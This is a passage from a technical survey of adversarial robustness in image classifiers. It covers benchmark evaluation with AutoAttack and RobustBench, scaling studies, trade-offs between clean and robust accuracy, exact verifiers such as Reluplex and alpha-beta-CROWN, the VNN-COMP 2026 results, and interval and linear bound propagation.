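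Because a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to each defence, RobustBench restricts which defences it will test. Under the rules in Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* entry, which reproduces the project's documentation, a defence must generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness when it classifies, and contain no optimisation loop. Diffusion purification, for example, uses randomness. It adds noise to an image, then uses a generative model to remove the noise before classification. Talluri describes work from 2025 in which attackers computed the gradients of diffusion purification correctly and sampled its randomness properly, and most of the defence's apparent robustness disappeared.

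RobustBench also accepts adaptive attacks and aims to list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured for each model. For its top entry in late 2020, that was 65.87%, from the developers' own attack, just below the 65.88% measured with AutoAttack. The gap can be larger. Talluri cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

Testing with PGD alone still exaggerates progress. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module that rescales a network's activations. On CIFAR-10, the module raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 49.1% to 58.7% against 20-step PGD, but only from 44.3% to 47.3% against AutoAttack. An older module in the same comparison raised accuracy by 2.2 points against PGD but lowered it by 0.6 points against AutoAttack.

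### The best results so far

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports the most reliable record on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, which is 73.71% robust accuracy with 93.68% clean accuracy. The network, WideResNet-94-16, has 94 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design. It has about 365 million parameters, judging by the sizes of shallower networks of the same type. It trained on 500 million samples. One in eight was a real CIFAR-10 photograph, and the rest came from a pool of 300 million generated images.

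The table compares it with earlier CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, all at ε = 8/255 except TRADES, which used a budget about 1% smaller.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10 images only, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
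| Additional real images, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 100 million generated images, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Mostly generated images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher figure, 75.28%. Amini and colleagues added an operation before each activation function in Bartoldson and colleagues' finished network. The operation replaces any value close to its average over the training set with that average. This erases many of the small internal changes that an attack causes. It also makes the gradient zero wherever the operation replaces a value, which is the same property that misled evaluators before.

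*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists the 75.28% network as the most robust on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that RobustBench ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' original network first. Both can be right if a stronger attack has since lowered the modified network's robust accuracy below 73.71%, in which case the apparent gain came from gradient masking.

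On ImageNet the usual budget is half as large, ε = 4/255. Amini and colleagues reported 62.12%, up from 59.56% for the network they started from, and the same caution applies. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranks a different network first, a Swin-L (a vision transformer with about 197 million parameters), and one of the modified networks sixth.

These figures drop quickly as the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that a small network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 47.0% at 8/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255. Guessing would give 10%.

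### Data

Robust classifiers can need many more training examples than accurate ones. Schmidt and colleagues proved this in 2018 for a simple kind of data, in which each example is a fixed class average plus random noise.

Suppose an input has 10,000 coordinates. Each is +1 or −1, in a pattern the learner does not know, plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. The other class has the same pattern with all the signs reversed. A learner with a single labelled example can use it directly as the weights w of a linear classifier. The score of a new example is then about 10,000 in the correct direction, with noise of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise, and an attacker can exploit every weight, including the noisy ones. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.5 can shift the score by 0.5‖w‖₁, or about 20,300, which is about twice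 the signal. If the learner averages ten examples, much of the noise in the weights cancels and the shift falls to about 7,500. The remaining margin is about 2,500, with noise of about 940, so the classifier is right more than 99% of the time under attack.

In Schmidt and colleagues' general result, the noise is about the most a learner can tolerate with only one example. Training a robust classifier then requires a number of examples that grows with ε²√d, where d is the number of coordinates, and no learning algorithm can do much better.

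The WideResNet-70-16 results in the table fit this. Robust accuracy was 57.14% with only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs and 65.87% with additional real images. Adding 100 million generated images instead worked about as well. This is a little surprising, because the generator had learned from the same 50,000 photographs and so added no new labelled ones.

Adversarial training also makes poor use of small datasets. In 2020 Rice, Wong and Kolter described robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images typically peaks soon after the first learning rate cut in PGD training and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. The decline is gradual and the network still resists PGD, unlike in catastrophic overfitting, where it loses that resistance within an epoch or so. They found that stopping PGD training near the peak gave almost all the improvement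 that newer methods had claimed over it. On the 2020 leaderboard, their early-stopped network had a robust accuracy of 53.42%, about the same as the TRADES network, which was half as wide.

Generated images reduce the problem because the network need not train on the same image many times. In Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments on scale, each network trained on almost every generated image only once. One network trained entirely on generated images reached 71.7% accuracy against AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for an earlier record-holder trained on both generated images and real photographs.

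### Scale

To find out how far more data and larger networks could take adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images each. They fitted the adversarial test loss with a formula that other researchers had used for language models:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the dataset grows, but E stays the same no matter how large both become. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on the quality of the generated images. The fitted formula predicted the losses for two image generators they had left out of the fit.

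With good images, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, according to the formula. Given ten times as much computation, each should be about three times as large. By this standard, the previous record-holder was too big for its training data. A network with 79 million parameters, less than a third as many as the record-holder, used the same amount of computation and reached 71.6%, about one percentage point higher.

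The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that approaching this limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their record network. Those 10³⁰ operations would take 25,000 of the fastest GPUs available in 2024 about 3,000 years.

The prediction extrapolates a curve across nine orders of magnitude from networks whose measured accuracy was below 75%. It also assumes WideResNets and one training method, and a better method could change all the curve's constants. The prediction is therefore a weak forecast of the final limit, but it is better evidence that scaling up the current method will bring slow gains that take a lot of compute.

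### Images that people also misread

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for independent evidence of a limit by asking people to classify attacked images. Their record-setting network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions and rated their confidence.

The three people were right on about 64% of these images on average. If they were also right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4 would score 85.31% on the same assumption.

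The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This made 727 images invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. For example, an attack might turn a picture of a horse into something that people also take for another animal. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%.

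Most research on bounded perturbations assumes that no allowed change alters what a picture shows. The study is evidence that this assumption sometimes fails for 32 × 32 photographs at ε = 8/255. To score 100%, a classifier would have to give the original label to pictures that people would now label differently.

The match between 90.46% and the predicted plateau is less impressive than it looks, though. People misclassified roughly 11% of the 2,629 images even when the images were unaltered, although they were about 25 points more accurate on these than on the attacked versions. So about 3 of the 9.5 points they lost come from small, unclear photographs rather than the attack. The study also had only three participants, all from the research team, and used perturbations made against a single network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations made against robust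 networks misled people more often than perturbations made against ordinary ones.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether more training data makes models more robust without adversarial training. They compared 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks, which included coloured geometric masks, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renderings, used no knowledge of the model and had no perturbation budget. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that an attack makes the model misclassify.

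Ten times as much training data lowered the success rate by 3.2 points on average, while a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4 points. The fitted line for data falls from about 36% at 1.2 million images to 23% at 22 billion. Even this probably overstates the effect of data alone, since models trained on more images also tended to be larger. Selecting the images carefully also mattered. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not match it. These figures cannot be compared with AutoAttack accuracy, because Zimmerli and colleagues did not search for the worst small perturbation.

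### Clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same architecture, where these were available. On average, the robust models were less accurate by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. These comparisons can understate the loss in accuracy, because many robust models had extra training images that the ordinary ones lacked.

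The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the size of the training set. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST. With more images the benefit shrank, and eventually the robust networks became less accurate than those trained normally. The researchers then built an artificial task in which any classifier with near-perfect clean accuracy must be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

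In this task, each example has a label y of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each with average ηy and random noise of standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly 50.8% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 1/√d = 0.01, so its mean is two standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. The sign of this average therefore predicts the label correctly 97.7% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

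An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 2η = 0.04 can lower every weak feature by 0.04 when y = +1 and raise it by 0.04 when y = −1. Their average then lies two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the classifier is right only 2.3% of the time. The same change barely affects the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature scores 95% with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues set the mean three standard deviations from zero in their own version, so the attack lowers the weak-feature classifier's accuracy from over 99% to under 1%.

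They proved that the conflict affects every classifier on this task. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The limit of 19δ arises because the attack makes examples of one class look like examples of the other. When an example with y = +1 and a correct strong feature is attacked, its weak features look like those of class −1, and only the strong feature still points to +1. The attacked example is then indistinguishable from an unaltered example with y = −1 whose strong feature is wrong. To be accurate on clean data, a classifier must answer −1 in that case, so it gets the attacked example wrong. The factor is 19 because correct strong features are 19 times as common as wrong ones.

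More training data would not help here, unlike in Schmidt and colleagues' problem, because even a classifier that knew the true distribution would have to choose between clean accuracy and robustness. Adversarial training would make the classifier rely on the strong feature, which would lower clean accuracy by 2.7 points in the version with two standard deviations.

If there is a trade-off, developers may want to control it. Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES for this purpose in 2019. They divided a classifier's robust error into two parts: the share of unaltered examples it gets wrong, and the share it gets right but that an allowed perturbation can flip. TRADES trains against both by minimising the average of

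L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ).

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities and S is the set of allowed changes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second list differs from the first and is zero when they match. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second term penalises any change in the output under attack, whether or not the original answer was right. A larger β gives robustness more weight.

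Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 after the attack. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the second term contributes 1.13, so training will mostly make the output more stable.

On the same WideResNet-34-10, TRADES had 2.2 points less clean accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' PGD training and 9.0 points more robust accuracy. Talluri cites a 2025 finding that TRADES can mask gradients at some settings of β, batch size and learning rate, which can make its measured robustness unreliable.

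Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that accuracy and robustness need not trade off on real images. They found that the closest two CIFAR-10 images from different classes are about 0.21 apart in ℓ∞ distance, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget ε of 8/255. If classes are more than 2ε apart, labelling every point by the nearest class is both accurate and robust, because a change of at most ε cannot move an image closer to another class than to its own. Tsipras and colleagues' construction does not meet this condition, because the attack there produces typical examples of the other class. On this view, clean accuracy falls because of how researchers train networks.

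But labeling points by the nearest class requires knowing where all the images of each class lie, including those outside the training set. Nobody knows how to learn that from 50,000 photographs. Also, although two photographs of different animals may be 0.21 apart, a change of 0.03 can sometimes make people mistake one animal for another. On such images, a classifier can be robust in the benchmark's sense only if its labels differ from the ones people would give.

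Results so far suggest that much of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is avoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues' network improved on Mądry and colleagues' by 6.5 points in clean accuracy and almost 30 in robust accuracy. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that correcting for misleading backgrounds improved both measures over comparable methods. But these results don't prove that the remaining gap will close.

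### Attacks outside the training threat model

Adversarial training targets the perturbations used in training, and a small budget in one norm can allow large changes in another. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the other standard setting for CIFAR-10, lets an attacker change a single intensity by half its range, 16 times as much as an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. Conversely, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 norm more than three times the ℓ2 budget. RobustBench ranks models separately for the two norms, so a high position in one ranking is no evidence about a model's position in the other.

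In 2023, Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The attacks included changes bounded by several norms, spatial distortions and colour changes. Average robustness had improved over time, but every model did worse than random guessing under the worst attack, according to Talluri. This result depends partly on the maximum attack strength, since any model fails if the attacker can change the input enough. Talluri also tested leading CIFAR-10 models and found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness across different kinds of attack. That figure comes from a single-author preprint and needs independent confirmation.

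Robustness to small perturbations can make a model worse at handling ordinary disturbances. The Ecosyste.ms entry includes a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole picture, which is a large change in every norm. But adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions in the same collection, which also include noise and blur.

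Training on a wider range of attacks helps only up to a point. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained an ordinary network, ResNet-50, on images, half of which had geometric masks drawn over them. The network could then handle masks with new shapes but not new colours. Six people tested on similar images scored above 93% even with the most opaque masks.

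## Exact verification: proving that no adversarial example exists

When all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail on an image, an adversarial example may still exist. An exact verifier checks each image separately. Given enough time, it either finds an adversarial example within the perturbation budget or proves that none exists.

The verifier solves a satisfiability problem by searching for an input that meets a list of conditions. For an image with label y and an ℓ∞ budget ε, every pixel intensity must stay within ε of its original value, each layer's outputs must be what the network computes from that layer's inputs, and some other label must score at least as high as y. An input that meets all the conditions is an adversarial example, and if no input can meet them, the network is robust on that image.

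In a ReLU network, nearly all of these conditions are linear. The budget gives two linear inequalities per intensity, and comparing two scores gives one more. A linear equation defines each unit's z as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Only the unit's last step, a = max(0, z), is nonlinear, and it is linear on either side of zero. An active unit has z ≥ 0 and outputs z, while an inactive unit has z ≤ 0 and outputs 0.

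### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, and the output

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1.

Suppose a positive output means the correct label. To prove that the label never changes, a verifier must show that no x gives f(x) ≤ 0. With two ReLU units there are four cases.

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | −1 to 0 | 0.1 |
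| Active | Inactive | 0 to 0.5 | x + 0.1, so 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Active | Active | 0.5 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Inactive | Active | None, since x would be at most 0 and at least 0.5 | – |

The output is at least 0.1 in every possible case, so it is always positive.

A network with n ReLU units has 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a practical verifier has to rule out huge numbers of cases at once.

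### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts by giving the variables values that satisfy all the equations, though some values may be outside their allowed ranges. It then picks an out-of-range variable and moves it back into range by adjusting others that still have room to move. This may push another variable out of range, so the process repeats. If every variable ends up in range, simplex has found a solution. If a variable is out of range and nothing it depends on has room to move, there is no solution.

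Reluplex represents each ReLU unit as two variables, z and a, and temporarily allows a to differ from max(0, z). It repairs a mismatched pair by changing one of the two variables. After repairing the same pair five times, it splits the problem into two cases, z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0, and solves them separately.

In the example network, p is the output of ReLU(x) and q is the output of ReLU(x − 0.5). The search starts at x = 0, where p and q are 0 and f is 0.1. Reluplex can bring f down to 0 by raising q to 0.1. But q can only be 0.1 if x is 0.6, and then p must be 0.6 too, which raises f to 0.6. Further repairs only create new conflicts, so Reluplex eventually splits on ReLU(x).

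If ReLU(x) is inactive, x is at most 0, so q is 0 and f is 0.1. If ReLU(x) is active, p equals x, and f ≤ 0 requires q to be at least x + 0.1. Then q is positive, so the unit that computes it must be active and q must equal x − 0.5, which contradicts q ≥ x + 0.1. Splitting on ReLU(x) alone therefore covers all four cases.

The same kind of deduction helps in larger networks. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the units, the ranges it deduced settled all the others. A contradiction can also let Reluplex undo several splits at once. If it is eight splits deep and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth, it can undo the last three together. Sometimes it needs no splits. On a small network that computes |x|, it found an input with an output of 0.5 by repairs alone.

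### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked by running the network once, but finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT, a logic problem with no known algorithm that is fast in every case. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and solving it means setting each variable to true or false so that every clause is true.

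To turn a formula into a network, write true as 1 and false as 0. A single ReLU unit can then evaluate the clause above:

1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r))).

This is 0 when p and q are 0 and r is 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that adds up n such clauses outputs n exactly when they are all true. A verifier that can determine whether the output ever reaches n therefore solves 3-SAT.

The construction must also keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. If every variable could be 0.5, the three terms in each clause would add up to 1.5 and every clause would count as true. For each variable x, the proof adds the quantity ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), where ε is now a very small number. This quantity is 0 in the middle of the range and rises to ε at either end. The published proof requires it to lie between 0 and ε, but every x from 0 to 1 already meets this condition. Requiring the quantity to be at least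 ε/2 repairs the argument.

NP-completeness describes the hardest networks someone could construct. How long verification takes on trained networks is a question for experiments.

### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers were exploring whether 45 small networks, taking up less than 3 MB, could replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers, whereas earlier specialised verifiers had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units.

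The first test compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries that all had solutions, with a limit of four hours. Reluplex solved every one within 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three, and none of the others solved more than two.

They then checked ten properties that the networks were supposed to have. The table lists seven of them, and Reluplex proved the other three.

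| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| No "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
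| "Strong right" if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out | – |
| "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" when vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | 1 | False | 11.1 hours |

For the last property, Reluplex found an input on which the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already revealed this kind of discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

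Katz and colleagues also tested one network for robustness around five arbitrary inputs, allowing each coordinate to change by up to δ. The table shows the results for three of those inputs.

| δ | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Adversarial example, 135 s | Proved, 863 s | Proved, 14,560 s |
| 0.075 | Adversarial example, 239 s | Proved, 436 s | Proved, 4,344 s |
| 0.05 | Adversarial example, 24 s | Proved, 99 s | Proved, 1,331 s |
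| 0.025 | Proved, 609 s | Proved, 53 s | Proved, 221 s |
| 0.01 | Proved, 57 s | Proved, 1 s | Proved, 6 s |

At point 5, the proof for δ = 0.1 took about 2,400 times as long as the one for δ = 0.01. In a larger region, more units can be either active or inactive, so the verifier has more cases to rule out. Proving robustness for all inputs at once is harder still, because the verifier has to compare two copies of the network over the whole input space. Reluplex could do this only for small networks.

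### Mixed-integer programming and branch and bound

In 2019 Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake evaluated robustness with mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit's weighted sum z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. An extra variable d, which must be 0 or 1, makes it possible to write the ReLU as four linear conditions:

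a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, a ≤ z − l(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces a to equal z, and d = 0 forces a to be 0. An optimiser can then look for the network's lowest possible output by branch and bound. It first lets every d take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easier linear problem. The minimum of this problem is never higher than the true minimum, so if it is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise the optimiser picks one unit, sets its d to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and computes a new bound for each.

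In the example network, letting d vary freely allows ReLU(x − 0.5) to be as large as 0.25(x + 1), the straight line between its values at x = −1 and x = 1. At x = 0 this line is 0.25, while the true value is 0. The lower bound on the output is therefore 0 − 0.25 + 0.1 = −0.15, which is negative and so can't complete the proof. After a split on ReLU(x), the output is exactly 0.1 in the branch with x ≤ 0. In the branch with x ≥ 0, the narrower range changes the line to 0.5x, so the output is at least x − 0.5x + 0.1 ≥ 0.1. Both bounds are positive, so one split completes the proof.

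The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, also uses branch and bound, but it usually avoids solving a linear program for each branch. It passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer and uses gradient ascent to find the slopes that give the tightest bounds. These steps run efficiently on a GPU. For smaller networks it still sometimes uses mixed-integer programming, taking tight values of l and u from its own bounds.

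### Results from the 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 queries in the main track. α,β-CROWN came first and settled 94% of the queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came a close second.

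The ACAS Xu properties are now easy to check. The competition gave each tool 116 seconds per query, and three tools solved all 186 queries, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. The third-placed tool, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per query | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
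|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10, ε = 1/255 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, networks with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network, Tiny-ImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

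The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 queries let the attacker change only one pixel, which leaves most of the network's units fixed. The vision transformers are more than 1,800 times smaller, but every pixel can change, and they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. All 36 results for traffic signs were counterexamples, so no tool proved any network robust on those images.

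These success rates also depend on which queries the organisers and participants chose. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet benchmarks and left out images that a basic method could verify. Running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, gives a better indication of overall difficulty. Although these classifiers were trained specifically to be easy to verify, 5% of the queries timed out. For one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, the verifier certified 60.3% of the images and timed out on 14.3%, so the network's true robustness could be from 60.3% to 74.6%.

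None of the competition's networks is as large as Bartoldson and colleagues' record-setting CIFAR-10 network, whose robust accuracy is known only from attacks.

### Bugs in verifiers

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no equally quick way to check a claim that none exists. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate, an early prototype with a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples, gave 955. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a correct one.

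The organisers can usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample to the same query. The tool ACT returned "proved" for all 200 vision transformer queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT may be better at these queries, but false proofs would probably go unnoticed because the benchmark leaves out most images with known adversarial examples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

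Two benchmarks test verifiers directly for bugs. One converts 100 logic formulas with known answers into ReLU networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof. The other, SoundnessBench, includes counterexamples that its designers hid from ordinary attacks. A simple tool that searches with PGD found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. α,β-CROWN also made its only error of the competition on SoundnessBench, where NeuralSAT made eight.

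Some tools return "proved" without having a proof. SobolBox, for example, estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples, a method its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers model a network as computing with exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the first addition rounds away the 1. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. The same network can therefore produce different outputs on hardware that performs the operations in a different order.

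In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that exploit this by detecting the precision and order of the calculations on the machine where they run, and behaving differently as a result. The networks misled every verifier they tested. They were designed to do so, so the result matters most to someone verifying a network from a supplier they don't trust. Rounding is much less likely to change the answer of an ordinary network whose scores are far apart. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ruling this out requires analysing the software that runs the network, and that attempts to do so have had mixed results.

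Verifiers make rounding errors too. Reluplex used floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 main simplex steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee them. Until 2026, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples slightly outside the allowed region, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. The rules now require a counterexample's input to meet the original limits exactly.

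### Writing the specification

Even a correct proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. One property required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the other aircraft was distant. Reluplex found that 35 networks could violate this property, and the researchers concluded that the property was wrong. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn after the danger has passed, and this behaviour turned out to be acceptable.

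Most specifications for images only set an ℓ∞ budget. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses a more realistic change, slight movements of a robot's camera, but these are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The aircraft properties are closer to what the developers care about, since they specify the advice the system should give. Proving them still doesn't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, and Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with a separate analysis of how the aircraft move.

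## Training networks whose robustness can be proved with bounds

Incomplete verification avoids the case splitting that makes exact verifiers slow. It uses a set that contains every output the network can produce from perturbed versions of an image, and that is larger than the exact set but easier to compute. If the correct label scores highest everywhere in the larger set, the network is robust on that image. If a wrong label scores highest somewhere in it, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that output.

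### Interval bounds

The cheapest method of this kind is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues introduced for certified training in 2018. It computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every unit, one layer at a time. Let c = (l + u)/2 be the centres of a layer's input intervals and r = (u − l)/2 their half-widths. A linear layer with weights W and biases b then has outputs between

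Wc + b − |W|r and Wc + b + |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For the first layer, c is the image and r is ε for every pixel intensity. A ReLU turns the bounds l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u).

The small network from the previous section, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1, outputs a value between 0.1 and 0.6 when x is between −1 and 1. IBP bounds this output as follows.

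1. The linear layer gives x between −1 and 1, and x − 0.5 between −1.5 and 0.5.
2. After the ReLUs, the two units lie between 0 and 1 and between 0 and 0.5.
3. The lowest possible output is 0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4, and the highest is 1 − 0 + 0.1 = 1.1.

Since the range −0.4 to 1.1 includes negative numbers, IBP fails to prove that the output is always positive. The intervals in steps 1 and 2 are exact, so the error comes from step 3. An output of −0.4 would require ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0.5, but the first holds only when x ≤ 0 and the second only when x = 1. IBP includes this impossible combination because it treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same x.

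How loose IBP's bounds are depends on how a network computes its function. The network 0.6 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x)) has the same output as f for every x. Here ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so 0.5 − ReLU(x) lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the outer ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5. IBP therefore gives a range of 0.1 to 0.6, which is exact. Training can therefore favour weights that make the bounds tight.

### Linear bounds

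Linear relaxations keep some of the dependence that intervals lose. In 2018, Wong and Kolter, and separately Zhang and colleagues with a method called CROWN, bounded each ReLU with straight lines. If a unit's weighted sum z can be anywhere from l < 0 to u > 0, its output a satisfies

λz ≤ a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. Because z is itself a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, CROWN can substitute these bounds backwards through the network until it has a linear function of the input, which is easy to minimise over the perturbation budget. Wong and Kolter started from a linear program that includes both a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, and bounded its solution with a single backward pass through a related network.

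In the example, ReLU(x) is at least λx and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0.25(x + 1), so

f(x) ≥ λx − 0.25(x + 1) + 0.1 = (λ − 0.25)x − 0.15.

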